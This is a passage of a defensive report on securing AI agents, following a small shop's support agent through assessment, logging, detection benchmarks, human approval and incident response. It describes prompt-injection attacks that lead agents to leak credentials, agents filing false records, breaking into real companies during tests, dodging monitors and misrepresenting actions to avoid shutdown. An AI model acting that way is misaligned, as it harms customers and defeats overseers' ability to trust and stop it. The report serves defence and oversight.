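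The agencies offer no evidence that these methods find more weaknesses in agents than ordinary threat modelling does. A full analysis also takes time and needs people who know the business as well as people who know the software. It is easier to justify for a group of agents that can move money than for one that drafts replies. But the shop's administrator could ask two support staff the questions in the third step in an afternoon.

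### What the workforce surveys can show

Surveys regularly report a shortage of AI skills in security teams. The largest is ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). Newer figures come from SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), Cisco's survey for the consortium's report, and a smaller ISC2 survey (2026) of people who already use AI at work. All three sponsors sell training, certificates or security products.

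| Sponsor | Sample | What it asked about | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | 16,029 security staff and managers, July–August 2025 | The skills their teams need most | AI, named by 41% |
| SANS Institute | About 1,000 respondents worldwide, published in 2026 | Whether their teams have the right skills for today's threats | 60% said they don't |
| Cisco | 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets, May 2026 | The skills hardest to find in entry-level candidates (up to three answers) | Hands-on experience with AI agents, named by 49% |
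| ISC2 | 856 security professionals who use AI, May 2026 | Whether AI has reduced the need for foundational security skills | 62% said it hasn't |

None of these figures measures how many teams could assess an agent. When ISC2 asked in 2025 which AI skills security professionals need, the most common answers were using AI to detect and respond to threats (42%) and using it in threat modelling and risk assessment (39%). Defending AI models from attack came third, at 35%. Much of the reported shortage is therefore a shortage of people who can use AI for security work, which is a different skill from securing AI systems.

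Cisco asked about new recruits, so its results don't measure what existing teams lack. The percentages for technical depth (48%) and interpersonal skills (45%) were so close to the figure for experience with agents that the consortium advises against ranking the three.

A deeper problem with self-reports is that people who have never assessed an agent may not know what skills they lack, so a confident team could be less able than a worried one. In the SANS survey, 27% of organisations reported breaches tied to gaps in their capabilities, but this figure relies on respondents' own view of what caused each breach, and nearly any breach looks like a skills gap in hindsight.

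The surveys are more useful for showing how respondents' complaints change. The share of ISC2's respondents who reported critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who considered their staffing about right rose from 30% to 34%. ISC2 stopped estimating the profession's worker shortage because respondents now put skills ahead of headcount.

Job advertisements are better evidence of demand than opinions are, because employers have to spend money to fill the jobs. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 28.5% of cybersecurity advertisements in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, twice the share a year earlier. In the United States, the median advertised salary for those jobs was 14.9% above the median for all cybersecurity jobs. Some of that premium may reflect seniority, and some advertisements probably list AI because it is fashionable.

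A direct measurement would involve giving many teams the same test agent with known weaknesses and counting how many each team found. None of the four surveys did anything like this.

### Specialists, retrained staff or AI testers

Ajay Hayre, who recruits security staff at the British firm Robert Walters, has seen businesses create AI-specific roles within their security teams (Coker, 2026, *Hiring for the AI Era*). A specialist can write attacks that a generalist wouldn't think of. This matters because when a less skilled tester finds no flaws, the result can lead people to trust an unsafe agent. A company that builds its own agents, or runs dozens with broad access, has enough work for a specialist.

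Most companies can't hire a specialist to assess their agents. They would also struggle to choose a good one, because an interviewer who has never assessed an agent can't easily judge a candidate's claim to have done so. A specialist who knows models but not access control might spend weeks testing an agent with hostile emails and never ask where a supplier keeps its access tokens, which was the weakness in the Salesloft Drift breach.

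Retraining existing staff avoids that problem, because they already know the organisation's accounts and logs. It also fits the six agencies' advice to handle AI within existing security work. Staff seem willing to retrain. In ISC2's 2025 study, 35% of respondents were learning about the risks of AI systems and 22% were learning how to audit them. Time is the main obstacle, as only 28% said their organisations allowed professional development during working hours.

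Staff also need somewhere safe to practise. The consortium recommends an isolated environment with disposable files, network access only to approved addresses, and credentials created just for the exercise. It stresses that limiting what the agent can reach matters more than being able to restore the machine afterwards. Building such an environment teaches staff a good part of what they need to assess a real deployment.

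The third option is to let AI systems do most of the testing while generalists supervise. The case for it is much stronger now that OpenAI's automated red-teamer has done far better than the human contestants in a copy of the Gray Swan competition. An AI tester can also repeat thousands of attacks after every change to an agent, which no human team would do.

But the competition's organisers had already written the scenarios and defined what counted as harm. In a real deployment, somebody has to decide that a leaked delivery address matters more than a badly worded reply, build the test copy, and check whether reported successes are real. Ian Molloy, who heads security research at IBM, warned in the consortium's discussion that people without expertise may trust an agent more readily and keep approving what it recommends. In ISC2's May survey, 89% of respondents said AI recommendations had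 led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. That figure doesn't show how often this happened, but it does show that checking is part of the job.

An AI tester is itself an agent told to attack systems, and Anthropic's models broke into real companies during poorly isolated tests. A generalist who can't verify that a test environment is isolated shouldn't supervise these tests.

Kam Karaji, director of cybersecurity at the National Football League, told Coker that people learn how systems behave and how attackers think by doing the repetitive entry-level work that AI is taking over. If AI also takes over routine testing, fewer people in the longer term will learn enough to check it. The consortium answers that reviewing and explaining an AI's output can preserve skill, and cites an experiment in which people who had practised with AI later performed better without it. However, that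 experiment was about writing, and its result may not apply to security testing because a missed attack is much harder to spot than a poor paragraph.

Retraining two or three people is the best starting point for an organisation with a security team of any size. These people can use AI tools to produce and repeat attacks, and bring in a specialist for the few agents that can move money or read sensitive records. A company that designs its own unusual agents will need a permanent specialist sooner.

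### What a small organisation can buy

The kettle shop has one administrator, no training budget and no use for a full-time specialist. But in ISC2's 2025 study, 70% of respondents at small organisations had experienced at least one AI-related security event in the past year, compared with 52% at the largest. Most of those events probably did not involve agents, since the category includes phishing that attackers improved with AI.

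An outside assessor can supply the skills the shop is least likely to have, which are writing attacks and interpreting variable results. Among ISC2's respondents, 20% said their organisations outsourced work to make up for missing skills, and 17% said they hired temporary contractors. The assessor will not know which refunds are normal, so a member of the support staff should take part. The shop should ask for the tests as well as a report, so that the administrator can run them again after any change.

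It also has to choose an assessor without being able to judge the work in detail. It could ask for a sample report and check whether the report gives the number of attempts, how much they varied and what counted as success, because a result of "passed" is of little use without those details.

Vendors' attestations are cheaper because the vendor has already paid for them. An attestation is a statement, often from an auditor, that a company meets certain requirements. One example is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. It can show that a vendor has an orderly process for handling AI risks, but not that the vendor's agent resists hostile emails. No attestation covers what the customer does later, such as connecting the agent to a database account that returns whole customer records.

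The shop would learn more by asking the vendor a few specific questions:

- Who attacked the product, and could they change their approach when an attack failed?
- Did the tests include the tools the shop plans to connect?
- How does the vendor store customers' tokens, and how quickly can it revoke them?
- Will it warn customers before it changes the model?

If a vendor can't answer these questions, the shop has a reason to buy something else. AbuGharbia argues that a buyer needs to know how these applications work to tell a well-designed control from marketing, so even here the administrator would benefit from spending a few days building a simple agent and breaking it.

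Some precautions need almost no expertise. The consortium proposes that every agent have a named owner who can say what it can access, which of its actions are irreversible, and who reviews its mistakes. If nobody at the shop can answer those questions, the shop can remove tools from the agent until somebody can. An agent that reads one order at a time and cannot open web pages needs far less testing than the one the shop first planned.

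## Recording and detecting what agents do

Testers can cover only the situations they think of, so once the kettle shop's support agent is answering real customers, someone has to notice when it does harm and work out why. Both jobs depend on records, but the records most companies already collect leave out the information needed to explain an agent's behaviour.

### What endpoint software sees

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, explain why the ride-hailing company Uber built its own monitoring system for agents, using an example similar to this one. A programmer asks a coding agent to summarise a ticket. The agent opens the ticket, reads the programmer's SSH key (a secret file for logging in to servers) and sends a web request to an unfamiliar address.

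The laptop's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software could record that a process belonging to the code editor opened the key file and then connected to an outside address, which an analyst might well find suspicious. But EDR would have recorded much the same events if the programmer had asked the agent to install new code on a server, because that also requires the key and an outside connection. EDR doesn't capture the programmer's request, the text of the ticket, the tool the agent called or the reason the model gave for opening the key. The request alone would largely show whether the activity was legitimate, because summarising a ticket doesn't require the key.

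EDR is still valuable as a second source. It gets its information from the operating system, so it can show when an agent's own record is false or incomplete.

### What to record

An investigator needs five kinds of information about each agent session:

| Information | At the kettle shop | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The ticket and the customer's email | Whether anyone asked for the action |
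| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote before it searched the database | How the model interpreted the request |
| Tool calls and results | Each query, its inputs and what came back | What the agent did, and what it had read by then |
| Identity | The agent's account and the person it was acting for | Whose authority it used |
| Configuration | The model version, instructions, tools and MCP servers | What the agent could do that day, and whether a recent change explains its behaviour |

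Logs need to include the results of tool calls because they contain the text that may have misled the agent. Developers may want to omit these results because they take up the most space, but if the shop kept only the database queries, an investigator could see that the agent had looked up a stranger's order and not find the email that led it to do so. The shop also needs to save the agent's configuration, including each tool's description as the model saw it, because a supplier can change the description later.

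The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies ask for most of this. They also want operators to log every change to an agent's identity or privileges, keep a single log of all messages between agents, and store tool results in a form people can read.

Stated reasoning is the least reliable of the five. The agencies recommend software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. This would help in the SSH key case if the model had written only that it was summarising a ticket. It would not help when an agent has misjudged its situation, because its reasoning and actions then match and both are wrong. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning had this problem during its intrusion.

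### Collecting records at the endpoint or at a gateway

Many coding agents save their sessions in files on the user's computer. A small program on each machine can read those files and send copies to the security team. Uber chose this method, which also lets it record the software packages and MCP servers installed on each machine.

A gateway is a server that all traffic between agents, models and tools has to pass through. Li and colleagues at Uber concede that a gateway is easier to set up but object that it requires changes to the programs that run the agents, doesn't work with responses that arrive a few words at a time, and receives only part of the context. For example, it might receive a request to read a file without the conversation that led to it. As a remedy, they suggest that agents attach the user's original request to every tool call. Their team had already rejected gateways,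 and they give little weight to a gateway's main advantage, the ability to block a request before it reaches its destination.

Neither method covers everything. A program on a laptop can't detect an agent that runs on a supplier's servers, and a gateway misses traffic that doesn't pass through it. The agencies warn that a tool may also operate outside the area an organisation monitors. The log would then show that the agent called the tool, but not what the tool did.

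The kettle shop has an easier option because it controls the harness and can have it write the whole record. A company whose employees use a dozen different products on their own laptops doesn't have that option.

### Log volume, staff privacy and tampering

Agents produce text much faster than people can read it, so one person can't keep up with the full output of even a single agent. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a paper on supervising several coding agents at once, cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens per second for coding agents, compared with about 5 for an average adult reader.

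Careless logging makes the volume much worse. Each time the harness calls the model, it normally sends the whole session so far. If a session has *n* steps that each add the same amount of text, a log that saves every call in full will store

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

units of text, although only *n* of them are new. For a session of 28 steps, that is 406 units instead of 28, or more than fourteen times as much. The agencies recommend storage-efficient logging without naming a method. Saving each message once and referring back to it would remove most of the repetition and lose nothing.

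A complete record contains sensitive information. The shop's log would contain customers' addresses and complaints. At a company that monitors coding assistants, the log would include whatever employees typed into them, which could be a question about a medical problem or a draft resignation letter. Uber removes the passwords and keys that its scanners find in its stored records, encrypts what remains, and lets only security staff read it. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

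Uber keeps the records for 13 months. That is a long time to hold employees' conversations, but a security investigator may have to trace a planted memory back to a session weeks earlier. One compromise would be to delete the full text after a few months and keep the list of tool calls for longer. Investigators of an old incident would then know what the agent did but perhaps not why.

An agent that can change its own log can hide what it did, whether or not an attacker is directing it. The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments from which they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Tallam proposes tamper-evident records, meaning that nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace. A common way to do this is to store in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches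 the fingerprint stored in the next.

These measures protect an entry after the harness has written it, but they don't help if the entry was false from the start, like those METR found in the records of some OpenAI agents. This is why the agencies also want several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the agent's record shows no web request but the network log shows one, someone should investigate. An insider could also switch off logging before an attack, as Dehghantanha mentions, so the security team should receive an alert when an agent is running but its records have stopped arriving.

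### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Telemetry is the data a running system sends out about what it is doing. If each product names the same information differently, a security team has to rewrite its detection rules for each one. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common telemetry formats, is trying to prevent this for agents.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields of a span, which is the record of one operation, such as a call to an agent. Each span must name the operation and the model's provider. When available, the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, and a conversation identifier should also be included. Token counts are recommended.

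By default, software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions doesn't record the messages to and from the model, the standing instructions or the tool definitions. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, so this default is sensible for a developer who only wants to know why an agent is slow. But a security team that accepts it will see that the support agent ran at 10:14 and used 3,000 tokens, without seeing the email it was answering. Even when messages are recorded, the conventions let software shorten long ones to save space, which could cut off the hostile instructions.

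The fields for agent calls don't include the person the agent was acting for, so a company that wants to trace delegated authority has to add that field itself.

OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions as in development, and they have changed often. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for telemetry, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including the first conventions for MCP in version 1.39. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a detection rule that looked for the old name would have stopped matching without raising an error. Earlier versions also logged each chat message as a separate event, which Greptime describes as painful to search in long conversations. Version 1.37 replaced these events with a field that holds the whole history the model received, which is easier to search but repeats earlier text with every call.

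OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only directs readers to a separate repository. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions there in June 2026 so they could develop at their own pace. By 21 August, it had made no official release from the new repository. A security team can still save work by adopting the conventions' shared names now, as long as it chooses one version and tests its detection rules before moving to another.

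### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of this, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets hired or who gets credit. That would probably include an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the kettle shop's support agent.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in automatic logging, as the unofficial guide Agent Liability EU explains. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Employers must inform workers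 and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

The duty to keep logs covers only logs under the deployer's control. If a supplier runs the agent and stores the logs, the deployer may have none to keep, so it would be wise to secure access to them in the contract.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Companies often replace the models inside their agents, so whether an agent stays exempt will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant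 change.

Security teams have little reason to wait for these dates, because investigators will need the records after any serious incident, whether or not the law required them.

### Rules, baselines and second models

Once the records exist, software has to pick out the few sessions that deserve attention. The agencies recommend using rules or behavioural baselines. A third method is to have a second language model read the sessions, which has become practical only recently.

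A rule describes something that should never happen, or that should always be checked. The shop could raise an alert whenever its agent opens a web address that doesn't belong to a courier. Rules run fast, take little computing power, and produce the same result every time. They suit agents with narrow jobs, because the administrator can write down most of what such an agent should do.

Rules work less well for agents that do many kinds of work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unregistered agents, demonstrates this with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary script that runs the same commands as an agent and makes the same pattern of connections. Any rule based only on behaviour must flag both or neither. The paper's detector tells them apart by also checking whether the program contacts a known AI service. This check identifies the agent but doesn't show whether it is doing harm.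 Attackers can also reword an instruction until it no longer matches a rule, and a rule applied to one event at a time will miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps.

A behavioural baseline describes an agent's normal activity, and monitoring software raises an alert when the agent departs from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests tracking each agent's error rate, the number of messages between agents, the tokens used for each type of task, and the share of tasks that need a person's help. These measurements are intended for reliability, but they can also reveal an attack. If the support agent normally reads one customer record per ticket and suddenly reads forty, the team can detect the change even if it has never seen that attack before.

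Unusual activity is often harmless, though. A product recall could triple the number of records the agent reads, and a new model could change its token use overnight. An attacker can also stay within the normal range by taking only one extra record per ticket. The agencies warn that detectors tuned to normal behaviour may not catch someone using a trusted agent's stolen identity until an obvious anomaly appears. If an attacker was already active when the software built its baseline of normal behaviour, the baseline will include the attack.

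A second model can compare an agent's actions with the request. It is the only one of the three methods that could infer, without a rule written for the case, that summarising a ticket doesn't require an SSH key. It can also explain its judgement to an analyst. But it costs more, takes longer and may give different answers about the same session. It also has to read the hostile text that misled the first model, so it could be misled too. A similar problem arose in METR's analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion.

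The methods work best together. A company can use rules for whatever it can describe exactly, use baselines for changes in volume, and reserve the second model for sessions that need interpretation.

### Uber's detection system

Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) is the most fully documented system of this kind in everyday use. Uber had been running it for more than ten months when Li and colleagues published their account in May 2026. By then it covered over 7,200 company MacBooks and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

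If a coding agent on one of those laptops read an SSH key while summarising a ticket, ADR would handle the session like this:

1. Once an hour, a program called the sensor reads the session files that coding tools such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code keep on the laptop. It pieces together the request, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and sends them to Uber's security systems. Each run takes about 0.18 seconds.
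2. A fast language model screens the session for signs such as injected instructions, access to credentials or risky combinations of ordinary steps. Its prompt tells it to pass on anything doubtful and dismiss only what is clearly harmless.
3. A stronger model investigates what the first one passed on. It can read the source code of the tools involved, look up known attack techniques and check Uber's policies, and it chooses which of these to consult.
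4. If the session still looks suspicious, it goes to a human analyst.

Uber also attacks the system offline. One AI agent proposes variations on known attacks, a second tries them in an isolated environment, and a third adds the instructive ones to the notes the stronger model uses. The software ranks each variation by how far it got, how harmless it looked and how much damage it could do. The settings make each round of the search smaller than the last, so the search always ends, but it may end without finding every kind of attack.

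In a controlled test, the team re-created a published attack. A hostile email created a ticket with hidden instructions, and a coding agent that read the ticket sent credentials to an outsider. ADR flagged the injection, the access to the credentials and the outgoing transfer. It also caught a simulated attack in an internal exercise.

Most of what ADR found in daily use was more mundane. It detected hundreds of serious credential exposures, in 26 categories, where someone had inadvertently shared a password or key outside Uber's network. Analysts soon had more of these alerts than they could review by hand. The credential had often left the company before the alert appeared, and Uber could only replace it.

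A sensor that reads agents' session files once an hour finds harm after the event, and a thief needs only seconds to copy a key. Hourly collection also leaves time for tampering. Agents' own tools can often change these files, so a hijacked agent might alter its record before the sensor next reads it.

Uber added a filter that scans each prompt before it leaves the laptop and blocks those that seem to contain a credential. The filter looks for known formats of passwords and keys and for random-looking strings, without using a language model. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. That figure doesn't cover ADR's main detector, and it doesn't measure how many credentials the filter missed. Uber arrived at this simple rule for its most common problem after ten months of work on an elaborate detector, and a smaller company could start with the rule.

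### How ADR performed on two benchmarks

To test the detector, Uber's team built ADR-Bench, a set of 302 agent tasks, 42 malicious and 260 harmless. The tasks use 133 MCP servers, and the malicious ones cover 17 attack techniques. The team also ran ADR on 93 tasks from AgentDojo, the public set of simulated workplaces that CAISI used, and compared it with three existing detectors.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks found (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks found (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
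|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

On ADR-Bench, ADR detected 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source product, flagged 19% of the malicious tasks and 15% of the harmless ones, so its alerts were almost no help in telling the two apart. ADR cost an average of 2.4 cents per task. If real sessions cost the same as test tasks, running it on 10,000 sessions a day would cost about $240 a day.

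The team that built ADR also wrote the benchmark, ADR-Bench, set up the rival products and ran the comparison. The systems' results are closer on AgentDojo, which the team didn't write. ALRPHFS raised as many false alarms there as ADR did and found 32 of the 38 attacks, while LlamaFirewall missed only one. AgentDojo contains only prompt injection, while ADR-Bench includes many other attacks and breaches of company policy that the rivals may not have been designed to catch. Some of ADR's lead on its own benchmark therefore probably comes from the choice of tasks. The team also uses both benchmarks to check changes to ADR's prompts and models, so they will become less independent as tests of later versions. Uber has published the benchmark, the sensor and the detection software, so others can repeat the comparison.

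ADR caught all nine attacks meant to bypass security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of five that abused permissions, for example by using a tool's excessive access to reach data. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is plausible because an agent that misuses its legitimate access looks much like one doing its job. Companies should therefore limit an agent's access in advance and not rely on a detector to catch its misuse.

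The fast first stage also let attacks through. When the team removed it and sent every task to the stronger model, the share of attacks found rose from 67% to about 80%. The first stage had evidently dismissed several attacks as clearly harmless, although its instructions were to pass on anything doubtful. Removing it also produced two false alarms, raised the cost by 29% and increased the average analysis time from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds. Since the records already arrive up to an hour late, another ten seconds would hardly matter. A company with a few hundred sessions a day could reasonably skip the first stage.

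The stronger model's detection rate fell to 57% without access to source code and to about 59% without the notes on known attacks. Removing the policy lookup made no real difference. A company that builds something similar should first make sure its detector has information about what each tool does.

The tests used GPT-4o for the first stage and Claude Sonnet 4 for the second. Both are old by now, and newer models would probably find more of the same attacks, but attackers have newer models too.

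### False alarms at 10,000 sessions a day

A detector can do well on a benchmark and still be useless in practice, because almost every real session is harmless. LlamaFirewall raised 40 false alarms in 260 tasks. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would get about 1,500 false alarms daily. If each took an analyst five minutes to dismiss, the company would need sixteen analysts who did nothing else.

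ADR raised no false alarms, which is much better, but 260 tasks is a small sample. By the 3/*n* rule, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or roughly 115 false alarms a day. On AgentDojo, ADR wrongly flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks, which would mean about 550 false alarms a day.

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common harmful sessions are. If *b* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* its false-positive rate, then

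precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With a detection rate *d* of 67% and a false-positive rate *f* of 1.15%, the upper limit for ADR, precision would be about 90% on ADR-Bench, where 13.9% of tasks are malicious. With the same rates, precision would be 5.5% in a company where one session in a thousand is harmful. Analysts there would find about seven real cases a day among some 120 alerts.

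For half the alerts to be correct in that company, the detector could raise only about seven false alarms per 10,000 sessions. To show that a detector meets that limit, testers would have to run it on about 4,500 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because benchmark tasks are not a sample of real sessions. Uber's team adapted some of the harmless tasks from other benchmarks and had GPT-4 write others. Such tasks tend to have one purpose and a clear end. In real sessions, programmers change their minds halfway through, paste in old passwords and ask about code spread over hundreds of files.

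Uber's experience in production supports this caution. Of the alerts that reached its analysts, 34% were real problems and 49% were false alarms. The other 17% correctly flagged harmless activity, mostly Uber's own security staff testing its defences. The false alarms came largely from long sessions on large codebases. Li and colleagues argue that many of these were cautious referrals of complicated sessions rather than errors as the benchmark defines them. Even if so, they take analysts just as much time to review.

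A precision of 34% is still far better than the 5.5% in the illustration. Perhaps ADR's false-positive rate is well below 1.2%, or perhaps harmful sessions are more common at Uber than one in a thousand, since employees leak credentials fairly often. Uber published what share of alerts were of each kind, but not how many alerts there were, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

False alarms are more manageable for the kettle shop. If its agent handles 100 tickets a day, a false-positive rate of 1.2% means about one false alarm a day, so the administrator can review every one.

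Too many alerts waste time and can also erode trust in the monitor. *Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a detector that interrupts programmers at every build would lose their trust within a day. *ParallelPilot* cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code inserted by an agent, even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends judging alerts by whether engineers learn to ignore them, and suggests that each alert state what is at stake and include a question the reader can answer in one line.

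### Measuring what a detector misses

Analysts who review only alerts will learn how many were false, but not how many harmful sessions raised no alert. To find that out, a team has to read some of the sessions that the detector did not flag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the results of such a review must be weighted to represent the whole deployment.

Suppose a detector flags 20 of a company's 1,000 sessions. Analysts review all 20 and find that 8 were harmful. They also review 98 of the other 980 and find 1 harmful session. Because they reviewed only a tenth of the unflagged sessions, that one stands for about ten. The detector therefore caught an estimated 8 of 18 harmful sessions, or 44%, rather than 8 of 9, or 89%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single missed session, and the team would need to review many more unflagged sessions to improve it.

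Uber reported no review of this kind, so its detection rate in production is unknown. The 67% applies only to the benchmark.

### Evidence from other deployments

No other company has published an account as detailed as Uber's. Hugging Face's monitoring, which also uses a language model, caught the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. That shows the approach can work outside a benchmark, but one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

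*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises METR's independent pilot assessment of how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, which found gaps in coverage. The monitoring did not cover agent traffic outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It also missed all calls to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work, so an agent could have delegated a harmful step without that step being monitored. Since a leading AI developer had such gaps, a company that buys agents from several suppliers should expect some too. OpenAI, by contrast, has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic.

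*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators should test whether agents can route their own traffic around the monitoring. Ordinary companies can run a simpler test. The shop's administrator could add an invented customer to the live database, email the support agent to try to make it look up that customer, and see whether an alert arrives and how long it takes. If the agent ignores the email, the administrator can run the same query by hand from the agent's account, which still tests whether the alert works.

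## Human approval, shutdown and incident response

An alert about the kettle shop's support agent helps only if somebody can act on it in time. People can approve an action before the agent takes it, supervise the agent while it works, or review what it did afterwards.

Suppose the shop now lets the agent issue refunds. An employee who confirms each refund is approving. An administrator who watches the open tickets and can stop a session is supervising, and a manager who reads thirty of last week's tickets is reviewing. Approval can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for each answer. Supervision doesn't slow the agent down, but it depends on the supervisor noticing a problem quickly. Review takes the least staff time, but it can correct only what is still reversible. The manager can cancel a discount code issued by mistake, but can't take back an address that the agent sent to a stranger.

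### Which actions need approval

Human approval is most useful for actions that are costly, hard to undo or visible outside the organisation. A £200 refund is costly, deleting a customer's record may be irreversible, and an email to a customer goes outside the organisation and can't be recalled. Looking up an order is none of these, and an employee who had to approve every lookup would have less attention left for the refunds.

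The shop could let the agent issue refunds of up to £20 without human approval. It would also need a daily limit on the total refunded, because an attacker who can't get one large refund may ask for fifty small ones.

The manager who would answer for a wrong refund should decide which of the agent's actions need approval, and the security team should advise on how an attacker might get around those limits. Developers know what the agent can do but often don't know how much harm a mistake would do. The model shouldn't decide, because an email that misleads it about a refund can also mislead it about whether the refund needs approval. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces, a policy on when to ask for confirmation helped one model much more than another, which supports keeping the decision away from the model. The harness should store the list of actions that need approval and block each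 one until it is approved.

### How carefully people check

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Most requests from a coding agent are reasonable, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does show why attention fades. If one request in 500 is harmful, a person who approves everything without reading will be right 99.8% of the time and may never learn about the harmful ones.

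The study cited in *ParallelPilot*, in which over half the developers accepted malicious code despite a warning, is better evidence of poor scrutiny.

People also stop approving individual actions as they get used to an agent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So they had partly replaced approving each action with supervising the agent as it worked. That may be sensible when a programmer can undo a change to code, but it would be a poor approach for an agent that makes payments.

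The most promising remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Anthropic found that letting its agent work freely within a set of approved files and network addresses cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Another remedy is to have a second model approve routine actions and refer only doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic's version missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task, so it is safer than switching off all permission requests but less safe than reading each one.

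Better approval requests also help, such as ones that show the customer's original email beside the agent's summary. The employee also needs enough time. A 150-word draft takes about 40 seconds to read at an average pace, so reading 100 drafts a day takes more than an hour, not counting time to check facts. If the shop allows ten minutes for the job, the employee can't read most of the drafts, so approval isn't a real check.

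A high approval rate can't show whether employees are paying attention. The administrator could test this by occasionally adding refund requests that employees ought to refuse, with the payments disabled, and counting how many they approve.

### Reaction time

An agent can act many times before a person can stop it. Suppose the support agent makes a tool call every three seconds. If the administrator sees an alert after two minutes and needs three more to find the right control, the agent will have made 100 more calls and, at one customer record per call, accessed the records of 100 customers. A harness that allows five records per ticket would have refused the sixth without waiting for the administrator.

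Software should therefore make the first response whenever the danger is easy to define, and people should decide what happens next. Some delay also comes from not knowing who is allowed to act. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about criminals who use agents to speed up intrusions, advises organisations to name the people who may carry out containment measures, and to approve and test those measures beforehand. If an administrator has to ring a director at midnight for permission to stop the support agent, most of the benefit of a fast alert is lost.

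If an alarm is false, automatic shutdown stops legitimate work. The shop's customers would then have to wait for a person to answer. A hospital or a power company might do more harm by stopping an agent suddenly than by letting it continue for a few minutes with fewer permissions. Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree that starts from what a team can isolate without breaking production and how much harm doing nothing would cause.

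### Stopping a compromised support agent

Saul also argued, in the abstract of a talk published by NIST (2026), that every phase of ordinary incident response needs rethinking when the target is an autonomous agent. For example, suppose an alert shows that the shop's agent read forty customer records while handling one ticket and then opened an unfamiliar web address. The hostile email that caused this also led the agent to save a false note in memory.

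The administrator first pauses the agent. An agent may be running in several places, so disconnecting one machine from the network, which is often enough to contain an infected laptop, may not stop it. The pause has to cover the current session, any other agents it started, and the trigger that opens a new session whenever an email arrives. The control must work from outside the model, because the model interprets a message telling it to stop like any other text and may not comply. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent may also misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. If the harness allows it, freezing the session is better than ending it, because some of the text the model was working from may not exist anywhere else.

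Next, the administrator revokes the agent's credentials. Pausing the agent isn't enough, because an attacker who has copied a key can use it without the agent. A stolen laptop usually puts one person's accounts at risk, while the agent may have separate keys for the mailbox, the database and each MCP server, and may have passed temporary ones to other agents. Saul recommends listing all these credentials in advance. Some services accept a revoked token until it expires, so the administrator may also have to block the agent's account in the database.

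The next step is to isolate the tools and memory. An MCP server might have supplied the hostile text or received the stolen data, so it should stay disconnected until somebody has checked it. The planted note can survive a restart, as some malware does, but a virus scanner won't recognise a false statement about refunds. The administrator should make the memory read-only and stop other agents from using it, but shouldn't delete it yet, because that would destroy evidence.

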